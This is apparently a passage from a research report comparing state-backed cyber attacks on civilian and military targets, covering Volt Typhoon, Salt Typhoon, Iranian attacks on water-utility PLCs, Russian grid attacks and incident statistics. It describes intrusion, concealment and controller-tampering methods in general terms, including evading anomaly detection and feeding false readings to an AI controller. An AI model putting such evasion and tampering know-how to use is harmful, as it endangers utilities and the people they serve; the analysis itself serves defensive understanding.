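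Volt Typhoon could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and its sessions averaged about four hours. It exploited more than 27 classes of device and reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain. It also used zero-days in several products that let companies manage many computers or network connections from one place. Breaking into one of these products could give the group access to many other systems.

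An intruder with a valid password can leave and come back, so four-hour visits are compatible with footholds of five years. Short visits also give defenders less time in which they might notice the intruder. According to Zetter, the group often erased its tracks before the victim knew of the breach. This makes it hard to tell how old a foothold is, and some victims have probably never found theirs.

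Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims over three years. Michael Horka, its lead researcher on the case, told Kapko not to treat this as a complete count. The total could be considerably higher, because the researchers can only notify the victims they find.

Zetter points out that officials had called Volt Typhoon extremely sophisticated for years while giving the public little evidence. Exploiting a year-old firewall flaw and a default password is weak evidence of sophistication. Silent Train is better evidence, and it suggests that the group's main strength is concealment. Horka described the effort as devoted purely to making operations hard to discover and trace, rather than to getting into the final targets. Few criminal gangs would go to such lengths to enter a water company's network secretly, particularly if they did not then steal or extort anything.

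### One attacker in both sectors

The victims of Silent Train include water, energy, telecom, rail and shipping organisations, as well as defence contractors, government agencies and organisations involved in military communications. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that the campaign also reached Energy Department facilities. Volt Typhoon therefore used the same system of relays against civilian and defence targets, and took similar care to stay hidden from both. This directly supports the resource view for break-ins, because a civilian utility faced the same attackers as a defence contractor.

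The group's choice of victims fits the resource view less well. Black Lotus Labs found that Silent Train kept returning to Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases, defence contractors and satellite operators. Horka told Zetter that the victims were diverse but all held positions of trust or provided access to networks and programmes important to the military. Demarest (2024) reported in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says* that attacks on services such as water, food delivery and health care could hamper an American military response.

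So Volt Typhoon seems to attack many civilian organisations because of what they do for the armed forces. Someone who holds the sector view could reply that these are military targets with civilian owners. If so, military importance still attracts strong attackers, but a civilian operator cannot tell from its sector alone whether it will face one. A phone company in Hawaii, for example, would need to know what its customers do. In the earlier inequality, V, the value of a successful attack, depends on how much the enemy's armed forces would gain from it.

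There is also more evidence of how the group gets in than of what it does afterwards. Horka has seen it take documents on military operations, as well as network plans and passwords, and thinks it combines pre-positioning with espionage. The 2024 advisory, however, described a group that barely touched its victims' data. Perhaps Volt Typhoon reads files only where they are worth reading and otherwise waits. In that case it would use the same methods of entry in the military and civilian sectors, but with partly different aims.

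Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group, has also worked in both sectors, and its main purpose appears to be espionage. AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, links it to China's Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, and dates its activity to at least 2019. CNAS's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* (2025) reports that the group got into nine major American telecom providers and compromised the data of thousands of users, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* reports that it reached metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) for more than a million mobile users. The group also reached the systems that carry out court-approved wiretaps, which could have shown it whom American investigators were watching.

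Between March and December 2024, Salt Typhoon was also inside the network of one state's Army National Guard, a reserve force that serves both the state and the federal government. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025) quotes a Department of Homeland Security memo, based on Pentagon reporting, that does not name the state. The group took administrators' passwords, network diagrams, a map of locations across the state and service members' personal information. It also collected the network's traffic with its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories. According to the memo, this could help the group break into those units too.

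In early 2024, Salt Typhoon stole configuration files from several government and infrastructure organizations, and it later used at least one of those files to get into another agency's network, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks*.

The military and civilian sectors were also connected in ways that could help an intruder. In 2022 the National Guard had hired AT&T, one of the telecom companies that Salt Typhoon breached, to modernise its internal network. A break-in at a phone company might therefore expose soldiers, though according to Defense One nobody has established whether the intruders got in that way. In about 14 states, Army National Guard units work with the centres that share information about threats, and in at least one state a Guard unit directly defends other networks, so a break-in at a military unit could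 leave civilian systems less protected.

In August 2026 the American authorities seized three internet domains belonging to another group, QTFY, which operated through a company in Nanjing. The Justice Department says QTFY offers hacking services to both the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Its targets included defence contractors, utilities, telecom companies and hospitals. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in September 2024 QTFY used zero-days in Ivanti software to enter three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other targets. One of its tools ran more than two million scanning and attack tasks in a single day in 2024.

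QTFY comes closest to showing whether attackers treat civilian and military targets differently, because Lumen's Black Lotus Labs observed the same scanning tool being used against different targets. The tool ran broad, repeated sweeps against well-defended military and federal networks, often returning very little. It probed selected companies, research bodies and infrastructure more quietly and precisely. The researchers think the sweeps were probably meant to map military defences over a long period.

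The tactics differed roughly by sector, although the tool and its owners were the same. The difference may come from how well the networks were defended rather than from their sector, because a network that reveals nothing leaves an attacker little to probe. But the reason might not matter to an operator choosing its defences. If military networks are usually better protected, a civilian operator could receive more of the skilled attention, which is the opposite of what the sector view predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one company's observations of one supplier.

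At least two more Chinese operations have targeted both military and civilian organisations. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs found that operators in China had used Raptor Train, a large botnet, to target military, government, telecom and defence-industry organisations in the United States and Taiwan. Lilac Typhoon, another state group, has used a single evolving relay network against military, infrastructure and communications targets for more than four years, according to Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train*. It therefore seems common in Chinese network intrusions for the same attacker to target both military and civilian networks.

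All these cases concern computer networks. A contractor's office system or a Guard unit's administrative network has much in common with a utility's network, so intruders can probably use similar methods against all three. The cases provide little evidence of how China would attack a drone or a missile battery in the field.

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China has usually denied responsibility for Volt Typhoon. Its officials have often blamed criminal groups or dismissed the claims as exaggerated, according to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*. Most of the public case against China comes from the American government, its allies and companies that sell security services.

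In December 2024 Chinese officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese side had linked years of break-ins at ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans in the room took the remarks as a tacit admission. According to The Tribune, a former official said the Americans also heard a warning about Taiwan.

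This is weak evidence on its own, since it depends on how one delegation interpreted vague remarks and on what some people later told a reporter, but it agrees with the technical evidence on who was responsible. If the remarks were a warning, they also suggest that China could use the access to make threats. A threat to an enemy's water supply can work without an attack if the enemy believes it. Such a threat requires the enemy to know about at least some of the break-ins, which conflicts with the effort to hide them. China may have wanted secrecy until the United States exposed the campaign in 2023, and then tried to benefit from the publicity.

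### Whether access would lead to lasting disruption

In July 2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said that Volt Typhoon had "really failed" in its attempt to persist quietly in American networks, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Silent Train findings suggest she was too optimistic, because by then the group had been using its new relays for well over a year. Walter may still have been right about the older footholds, which the agencies had been finding and helping victims to remove. Losing a foothold sets the group back, because it has to break in again to regain access.

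Even an intruder with good access would still have to cross from the office network into OT, as Volt Typhoon is confirmed to have done once and apparently failed to do at Littleton. It would also need to understand the equipment well enough to cause damage that staff could not quickly undo. CARR's victims usually operated their equipment manually until their screens were working again. To affect a whole region, the group would have to do all this at many utilities at about the same time, using passwords that might have changed since its last visit. Bamber and Shelley's database still records the incident as data theft and hijacking.

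A short disruption, however, might be all that China wanted. If the aim is to slow an American response over Taiwan, a few days without reliable power or communications at a port or near a base could matter a great deal. Telecom networks may be more worrying than power or water systems, because an intruder who controls a network's management systems could interrupt service without reaching any industrial equipment. The evidence seems sufficient to expect some local and temporary disruption in a war, but it is much weaker for a long national blackout.

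Nobody has yet reported Volt Typhoon cutting off water or power. This could be because the group is unable to or because it has decided to wait. In peacetime, a state that could do damage but feared retaliation would behave much like one that lacked the ability.

### AI in the affected networks

None of these investigations found that the intruders had attacked an AI system. CISA and its partners said Volt Typhoon could reach server-room cooling, cameras, and energy and water controls. Silent Train's device classes included edge devices, management tools and the systems that check users' identities. The Littleton intruders wanted data on operational technology.

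The intruders may still have been able to reach AI systems. Some of the hundreds of victims, many of which were telecom companies, universities and defence contractors, very probably used machine learning. An intruder with administrator accounts for a whole Windows network could usually open a server that belonged to it, including one that stored a model or its training data. Investigators looking for stolen passwords and deleted logs might not have noticed a copied model or a few altered training examples. This supports the claim that civilian AI is exposed when the systems around it are, but it does not show that any state made use of that exposure.

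The agencies suggested that Volt Typhoon may sometimes have used stolen accounts only during working hours, which is the closest any of these cases comes to an attack on AI. Many security products learn how each account is normally used and raise an alert when something unusual happens. An intruder who studies the staff's routine and imitates it gives such a product inputs it will accept as normal, much as the enemy in Kott's forecast studies a vision system and adapts to it. But the agencies were not certain that Volt Typhoon did this, and they did not say whether machine learning produced any of the alerts it may have been avoiding. The group would have had the same reason to keep to working hours if the alerts came from a simple rule about late-night logins.

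## Investigations of wartime attacks on civilian utilities

As far as anyone has reported, Volt Typhoon has never used its access to shut anything down. Hackers linked to Iran went further in 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. The main official account is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other American agencies, published on 7 April and expanded on 22 July. According to the agencies, the hackers had been disrupting these controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March, probably in response to the war.

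### How the hackers altered the controllers

Some utilities connect their PLCs to the internet, often through a mobile-phone modem, so staff can watch or adjust distant equipment. The hackers rented servers abroad, ran the manufacturers' own programming software on them, and connected to controllers that anyone could reach. They copied each controller's project file, which holds its program and settings. Then they changed or deleted parts of the program and altered the values on the operators' screens.

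In April, the agencies had reported only stolen project files and false values on screens. By July they had found that the hackers had also disabled critical alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site the hackers loaded a project file that kept the program's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Whoever wrote it probably understood the plant's program fairly well, apparently better than CARR understood the systems it attacked. Still, the agencies knew of only a few cases in which the campaign had disrupted operations or cost the victim money.

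The agencies called the hackers "Iranian-affiliated" and compared their work to earlier attacks by CyberAv3ngers, a group the agencies tie to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, went further in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), naming CyberAv3ngers as the attacker and reporting targets in Britain as well as the United States.

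IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a news summary of that research, reports that the group spent 18 months building up its rented servers and needed no custom malware. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) counts more than 65 machines, rented from six European companies and loaded with legitimate engineering software. Their traffic could look like an engineer's to a utility's security tools. Each month from March to June 2026, one Swiss server gained software for another family of industrial equipment. That server is also on the FBI's list of addresses the hackers used, so Unit 42 and the agencies seem to be describing at least partly the same operation.

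CyberAv3ngers had been much cruder in 2023. That November, a month after the war between Israel and Hamas began, the group started breaking into Israeli-made Unitronics controllers. It left a message on their screens calling all equipment made in Israel a ["legal target"](S18).

The hackers compromised at least 75 devices, and the FBI and its partners found victims in several American states and in other countries. According to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), the controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. The hackers also replaced the programs on some controllers, so the 2023 attacks went beyond vandalism. Their main advance by 2026 was the ability to change part of a program and leave the rest running.

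### The July lockouts

The largest wave began a few days after the agencies updated their advisory. On 26 and 27 July, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a stored supply, and workers had the pump running under manual control within a couple of hours. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials briefly told residents to boil their water.

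*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, describes how the hackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set passwords on them, which locked the operators out. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and the effects included flooding and lost pressure. Low pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA added that some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period.

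Estimates of the total vary. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts at least 12 states and 100 municipalities affected in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. A separate CSIS study, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), lists 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. The study rates one attack, in Georgia, as medium in severity and the rest as low or medium-low.

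All these figures depend on who investigated. In *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, the pseudonymous security blogger cyberwarrior76 points out that one Georgia utility took a week to reclassify a pump failure as a possible cyber attack. A small utility with no monitoring might never do so.

The blogger also asks why the pumps stopped, since changing a controller's address or password stops operators from monitoring it, but the controller should keep running its program. Perhaps the hackers also switched some controllers out of their running mode, or altered their programs, as at least one victim reported. Or perhaps some pumps relied on signals from elsewhere in the network, such as the level in a distant tank, and stopped when the signals did. These are inferences, and different sites may have failed for different reasons.

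Attacking dozens of utilities in two days may not have required a large team. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network setups, installed by outside contractors. A hacker who worked out how to lock out one of a contractor's customers could use the same method on the others.

### How sure investigators are about Iran

The American government has firmly attributed the 2023 attacks to the IRGC, and the agencies attribute the campaign that began in March 2026 to Iranian-affiliated hackers. The attribution of the July lockouts is less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported on 30 July that a preliminary American analysis pointed to Iran. The FBI named no country in its notice that day. On 2 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence agencies had reached no definite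 conclusion, and that President Trump had blamed Minnesota's government instead.

By 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) had reported that American intelligence agencies blamed the IRGC for the attacks. Two days later, McLaughlin reported that the government had still not officially named anyone, but an unnamed expert told her of intelligence linking the attacks to the IRGC.

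McLaughlin also found that no Iranian group had taken credit, but CSIS reports that CyberAv3ngers did. The group may have claimed credit later, but its claim would be weak evidence of responsibility because it has previously claimed break-ins in Israel that never happened.

The blogger cyberwarrior76 argues that the press treated two separate campaigns as one. The hackers in the spring campaign copied and studied the programs of newer controllers, while those in July locked operators out of older, simpler ones. In the blogger's view, only the timing and the choice of sector connect the two campaigns. This seems a fair warning against treating the attribution of one as proof of who was behind the other. However, the altered programs at one July victim are a further similarity, and Iran could have been behind both.

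Even if the hackers were Iranian, Iran's leaders may not have ordered the attacks. CSIS suggests that the war had damaged the government's communications and scattered its chain of command, so middle-ranking officers could have acted alone. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iranian hackers want both to frighten Americans and to show their bosses that they are contributing to the war. Under either explanation, the government need not have considered the value of Braham's water pump.

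### Why weak defences mattered more than Iran's wealth

There is no sign that the hackers needed a zero-day in any of these waves. The advisory on the spring campaign states that it describes opportunistic targeting, not a new vulnerability. McLaughlin reports that the July hackers went after exposed devices, including some with default passwords. The blogger thinks many of the devices had no password, because the FBI wrote that the hackers turned password protection on. In either case, the hackers did not need a government's budget to get in.

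Money and patience probably helped the attackers afterwards. The spring campaign involved servers rented for 18 months, software for equipment from several manufacturers, and people who could read a control program. But a well-organised criminal gang could probably afford the servers, and people outside government also have the engineering skills.

This complicates the resource view, because an attacker's resources may determine how much pressure it can apply but don't predict the damage well when the target has left its controls open. In the earlier inequality, an exposed controller raises p, the chance of success, and lowers C, the cost of trying, whatever the attacker's resources. Extra resources start to matter once the operator has closed the easy ways in. The timing also fits the inequality. The hackers controlled some of the servers by January 2025, but the disruption the agencies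 describe began around the start of the war, when Iran had less to lose from further retaliation.

These cases can't show that a well-defended utility would have been safe from Iran, because hackers who look for easy victims don't test well-defended ones. CSIS argues that war encourages hackers to choose easy victims, because quick attacks on poorly defended systems suit the pace of a conflict better than tailored attacks that take years to develop.

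It is also unclear whether the victims' military value mattered. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran was showing it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, but attacking small towns in Minnesota would be an odd way to show this. Small Wars Journal suggests that the hackers may have chosen the state because of its prominence in that year's elections. A contractor with many customers there would be a simpler explanation for the concentration, but nobody has confirmed either explanation.

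### What a false reading could do to an AI controller

None of these investigations reported an attack on an AI system. But the hackers changed the readings on operators' screens, and an AI controller that took its data from the same source would act on the false values.

Suppose a water tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 95% full, but hackers make its level read 40%. An AI controller is set to keep the tank at 85%. The pumps bring in 100 cubic metres an hour and customers use 40, so the tank gains 60 an hour.

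- The controller calculates that it must add 450 cubic metres, which will take 450 ÷ 60 = 7.5 hours.
- The tank has room for only 50 cubic metres, so it overflows after 50 ÷ 60 of an hour, or 50 minutes.
- If the hackers make the false level rise by a believable 6 percentage points an hour, the controller pumps for the full 7.5 hours and spills 400 cubic metres.

A faked high reading is also harmful. If the tank is 40% full but reads 95%, the controller leaves the pumps off. Customers empty the tank in 400 ÷ 40 = 10 hours, and the pressure falls.

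A controller that compared the tank's level with the flow through the pipes could catch a crudely faked reading. It would reject a sudden drop from 95% to 40%, because losing those 550 cubic metres should take nearly 14 hours even with the pumps off. Hackers could get round this check by changing the reported level slowly, or by falsifying the flow readings too. A separate float switch that cuts the pumps when the tank is nearly full would be a better safeguard, provided it does not rely on the controller's program. In the spring campaign, the hackers disabled shutdowns that relied on that program.

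The effect of a false reading on an AI controller depends largely on where the AI gets its data. Changing the number on a screen does not necessarily change the number inside the PLC, so an AI that read the sensor directly might be unaffected. An AI that relied on the screen would be misled, as would a human operator, but the human might hear the tank overflowing.

This exposure still comes from the systems around the AI and is not evidence that states are targeting AI. The problem could soon be practical. McLaughlin reports that DARPA-funded researchers at Vanderbilt University are training AI agents to defend water systems in real time. Such agents would presumably have to judge whether the readings they receive are true.

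### AI-written attack scripts

Attackers are already using AI against the same kind of equipment. In August 2026, another joint advisory, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), warned that hackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts combined public information about known flaws with a freely available programming library, and were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. They could read and change a controller's memory and program.

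The agencies judged that the hackers were mostly exploring targets and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption. They thought AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts. The scripts still relied on known flaws and weak passwords, which matches the NCSC's finding that AI was making familiar attacks easier without adding new ones.

The advisory refers only to "threat actors" and does not connect them to the July lockouts, so it is not evidence that Iran used AI against Minnesota. AI was the attacker's tool here, not the target. The advisory does suggest that the skill to tamper with a control program, which set the spring campaign apart from CARR, may soon become less scarce.

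### Russian attacks on power and communications

Russia has a longer record of disrupting utilities. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the hackers sent infected email attachments, stole passwords, studied the networks for months, and then used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers. They also disabled equipment that linked the control centres to the substations, so engineers had to restore the power by hand.

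A year later, malware called Industroyer, or CRASHOVERRIDE, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It could send commands to substation equipment without a human operator. Slowik (2019), in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, argued that the hackers had wanted to do lasting physical damage. The malware was also meant to disable protective devices, which would have left equipment at risk when engineers restored power, but coding errors made this fail. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers from the GRU unit that researchers call Sandworm over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

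Sandworm attacked Ukraine's power grid again after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainian defenders stopped one attack in April 2022, but another caused a blackout that October, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Mandiant, 2023). The hackers used a function of the control software already installed, and the blackout coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Mandiant did not publish how many people lost power or for how long.

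The attack on the satellite company Viasat is harder to class as civilian or military. Shortly before the invasion began on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on its KA-SAT network, which served Ukraine's armed forces and civilian customers across Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept turning. Viasat's account, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), traces the break-in to a misconfigured remote-access system. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. The military effect is uncertain because a Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had used the network mainly as a backup.

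In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without normal service, in many cases for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May. He was fairly sure they belonged to Sandworm. He also said the attack had little effect on the army, which did not rely on the civilian network.

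Poland was not at war when hackers attacked its energy sector on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska (2026), the country's cyber emergency team, describes the attack in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The hackers hit at least 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment at the wind and solar sites and cut off remote contact with the sites, which kept producing electricity. They also failed to interrupt the heat supply. Some of the devices they entered through did not require a second proof of identity, and some of the control equipment still had default passwords.

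Investigators disagree about which Russian group carried out the attack. CERT Polska linked the servers used in it to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, and Dragos attributed it to a group that overlaps with Sandworm, both with only moderate confidence. The dispute matters more for predicting future attacks than for Poland's defences, because the FSB group had mostly been known for spying, and sabotage would be a significant change in its behaviour.

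In the Viasat and Polish cases, as in Minnesota, careless configuration let the hackers in. But Industroyer took specialists to write, and Kyivstar's attackers stayed hidden for months before destroying anything. Resources seem to have mattered less for getting in than for what the hackers could do once inside.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a reason why such attacks often disappoint the states behind them. He argues that attackers usually have to trade off speed (how quickly they get a result), intensity (how much damage they do) and control (over the target's systems and the consequences). Hackers have to work secretly through machines that somebody else designed. If they hurry, they learn less about those machines and make more mistakes. If they aim for greater damage, they run a greater risk of discovery or unintended effects.

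Maschmeyer developed the argument partly from Russian operations in Ukraine, including the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, so only the later cases can serve as independent tests. The July lockouts were quick and widespread, but their effects were mostly limited. The hackers also had poor control over those effects, since the same kind of tampering stopped pumps at some utilities and only blanked screens at others. The attack on Kyivstar did severe damage but took at least seven months of access. In Poland, the hackers damaged equipment at many sites on a single day without causing a blackout.

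The Viasat attack comes closest to an exception. It was intense and came at almost exactly the right moment for the invasion. But it also reached German wind turbines that Russia had no obvious reason to disrupt, which suggests limited control, and nobody has established how long it took to prepare. The blackout of October 2022 is another possible exception. Mandiant thought Sandworm could have developed the part that attacked the control system in as little as two months. The size of the blackout is not known, so it is hard to tell whether the hackers gave up intensity for speed.

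The cases also suggest that the trade-off constrains attackers less than it first appears to. A state can do the slow work before a war and then strike quickly, as the 18 months of preparation by CyberAv3ngers suggest. It can also reuse its tools, as CSIS notes that Russian hackers did in Ukraine to keep up a high rate of attacks. Weak defences help too, because a controller with no password takes little time to enter, however ambitious the attacker is. If AI speeds up the writing of attack tools, as the NSA and its partners think, attackers will need less time to prepare a given amount of damage. The trade-off could still hold for a particular attacker and target even as it constrains attackers less in general.

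The argument is also hard to refute. Intensity and control have no agreed units, so a defender of the theory can usually find something that the attacker gave up. A clear counterexample would be an attack that took only days to prepare, caused a long regional blackout, and affected nothing else, but none of these attacks met all three conditions.

Maschmeyer's reasoning applies to both civilian and military targets. An intruder in an army's network also has to stay hidden and learn how the machines work, so for this kind of attack the argument fits the resource view better. But a state at war may also be able to fire a missile at a power station, which doesn't require spending months inside the target's network. Cyber attacks on utilities may therefore be most useful against places that a state cannot reach with missiles or does not dare to hit, such as Minnesota and Poland.

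## Counts of whom states attack and who attacks civilians

Volt Typhoon and the Minnesota lockouts made the news partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary civilian organisation faces a state-backed attacker. Counts of incidents can help estimate the share of states' attacks that fall on military targets, rather than civilian government or private ones, and the share of attacks on civilian organisations that come from states. These shares have to be measured separately, because states could aim mostly at civilians even if criminals carry out most attacks on civilians.

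### How many state attacks hit military targets

Two public datasets record the targets of state attacks, but the overviews that their makers have published do not give the military share.

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers incidents between pairs of rival states. Its second version, which Maness, Valeriano and colleagues describe in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, holds 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruption, and 10.7% were more serious attacks that degraded the target. No incident scored above six on a ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death. The article does not divide the targets into military, civilian government and private. The dataset also stops before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and leaves out criminals and non-state groups, although it marks incidents that a third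 party launched.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, is more current. Its coding rules (EuRepoC, 2023) treat the military as one subcategory of "state institutions", alongside ministries, courts and a civil service category that includes public schools. The overall share for state institutions therefore counts army headquarters and schools together. One incident can have several target codes, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Some of the data files also spread a single incident over several rows, so counting rows instead of incidents inflates the total.

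*2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) counted 179 operations against targets in the European Union in 2025, down from 211 in 2024. The number of targets affected rose from 357 to 388. Critical infrastructure accounted for 87 incidents, most often in transport (18) and health (15). These totals include operations by criminals, and the paper sorts victims by civilian sector without separating out the armed forces.

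Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) reports that states had notably expanded their targeting of communications, research and academia, mostly for espionage. Most publicly known state attacks probably fall on civilians, but none of these sources supports a percentage.

The public record probably understates the military share, because armed forces have good reasons to keep a break-in secret and few legal duties to announce one. Most of what the public knows about Salt Typhoon's break-in at the Army National Guard, for example, comes from one government memo. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset relies on public sources and was compiled with help from US Army Cyber Command, among others. It acknowledges that the involvement of government staff creates a bias that can be moderated but not removed.

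### How many attacks on civilians come from states

For the second question there are several annual reports, all with different samples.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the broadest count. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms, supplied data on more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. State-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15% of the breaches for which Verizon classified an outside attacker. Organised criminals appeared in 87%, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies.

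Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports a much lower figure: espionage alone was behind 4% of attacks with a known motive, while extortion or ransomware was behind at least 52%. The sample is the cases that Microsoft's own incident responders investigated. In a fuller breakdown, Microsoft found an extortion component in 33% of attacks and "ransomware or destructive activity" in 19%. Those two figures add up to 52%, so the share that Microsoft attributes to financial gain may include some sabotage, which is often the work of states. The breakdown also puts data theft at 37%, which may be the work of governments or gangs. The 4% is therefore better read as the share of plain espionage than as the share of state attacks.

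*Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (Paganini, 2025) describes ENISA's analysis of nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, classed 7.2% of them as cyberespionage, the main activity of state-aligned groups. Public administration was the most frequent target, at 38%. According to ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU with AI-driven phishing*, the attacks on public administration were mostly activism and state-linked espionage against diplomatic and government bodies.

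These estimates of 4%, 7.2% and 15% measure different things, so their spread is not a margin of error. But each implies that a civilian organisation is far more likely to face an attacker other than a state-backed spy.

The averages hide large differences between civilian organisations. In Verizon's data, espionage was a motive in 2% of healthcare breaches where the motive was known, 15% in manufacturing, 19% in retail and 33% in public administration. Among organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff, the share of financially motivated breaches rounded to 100%. (The public administration figure may not be purely civilian, because the industry codes that Verizon uses put the armed forces in that category.)

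The EU's own institutions are a clearer case of civilian bodies that attract state attackers. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that defends them, attributes 38% of recorded malicious activity to espionage and pre-positioning and 30% to cybercrime. This mix of attackers is very different from a hospital's, which supports the resource view's claim that "civilian" is too broad a category to predict who will attack. But the sector view's assumption of a weaker opponent is usually right for a small business with no special value to a foreign government.

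### Why the two shares can point in opposite directions

A count of whom states attack gives the share of all state attacks aimed at one kind of target. A count of who attacks civilians gives the share of all attacks on civilians that states carry out, so only this share depends on how often criminals attack. The figures below are invented.

| Target | Attacks by states | Attacks by criminals | Share by states |
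|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 80 | 1,520 | 5% |
| Military | 20 | 20 | 50% |

In this example, 80% of state attacks hit civilians, but states carry out only 5% of attacks on civilians. Defenders of the resource view could accurately cite the first figure, and defenders of the sector view the second.

The example also shows why a high civilian share among state targets is weak support for the resource view, since there are far more civilian organisations than military ones. Suppose there are a million civilian organisations and a thousand military ones. A civilian organisation then has an 80 in 1,000,000 chance of a state attack, and a military one has a 20 in 1,000 chance, which is 250 times as high. States could direct most of their attacks at civilians and still be much more likely to attack any given military organisation. To compare the sectors properly, researchers would need to know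 how many organisations are at risk in each and how many attacks hit military ones, but armies mostly don't publish the number of attacks against them.

### Counting incidents and counting days

Counting intrusions also gives a ransomware attack that lasts a weekend the same weight as a spying operation that lasts a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states carry out 5 of 100 intrusions and stay 300 days each time, while criminals carry out the other 95 and stay 10 days each time. States then account for 1,500 compromised days and criminals for 950, so states carry out 5% of the intrusions but account for 61% of the compromised days.

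More generally, if states carry out a share s of intrusions and stay r times as long as everyone else, they account for more than half of the days whenever

r > (1 − s) / s

State intruders have to stay more than 19 times as long when s is 5%, but 5.7 times as long is enough when s is 15%, as in Verizon's data.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) provides real figures for r, drawn from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Google's incident response firm. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before discovery, but the median in espionage cases was 122 days, 8.7 times as long. The table combines these times with the two very different estimates of how common state attackers are.

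| Basis | State share of intrusions | Days per state intrusion | Days per other intrusion | State share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 300 | 10 | 61% |
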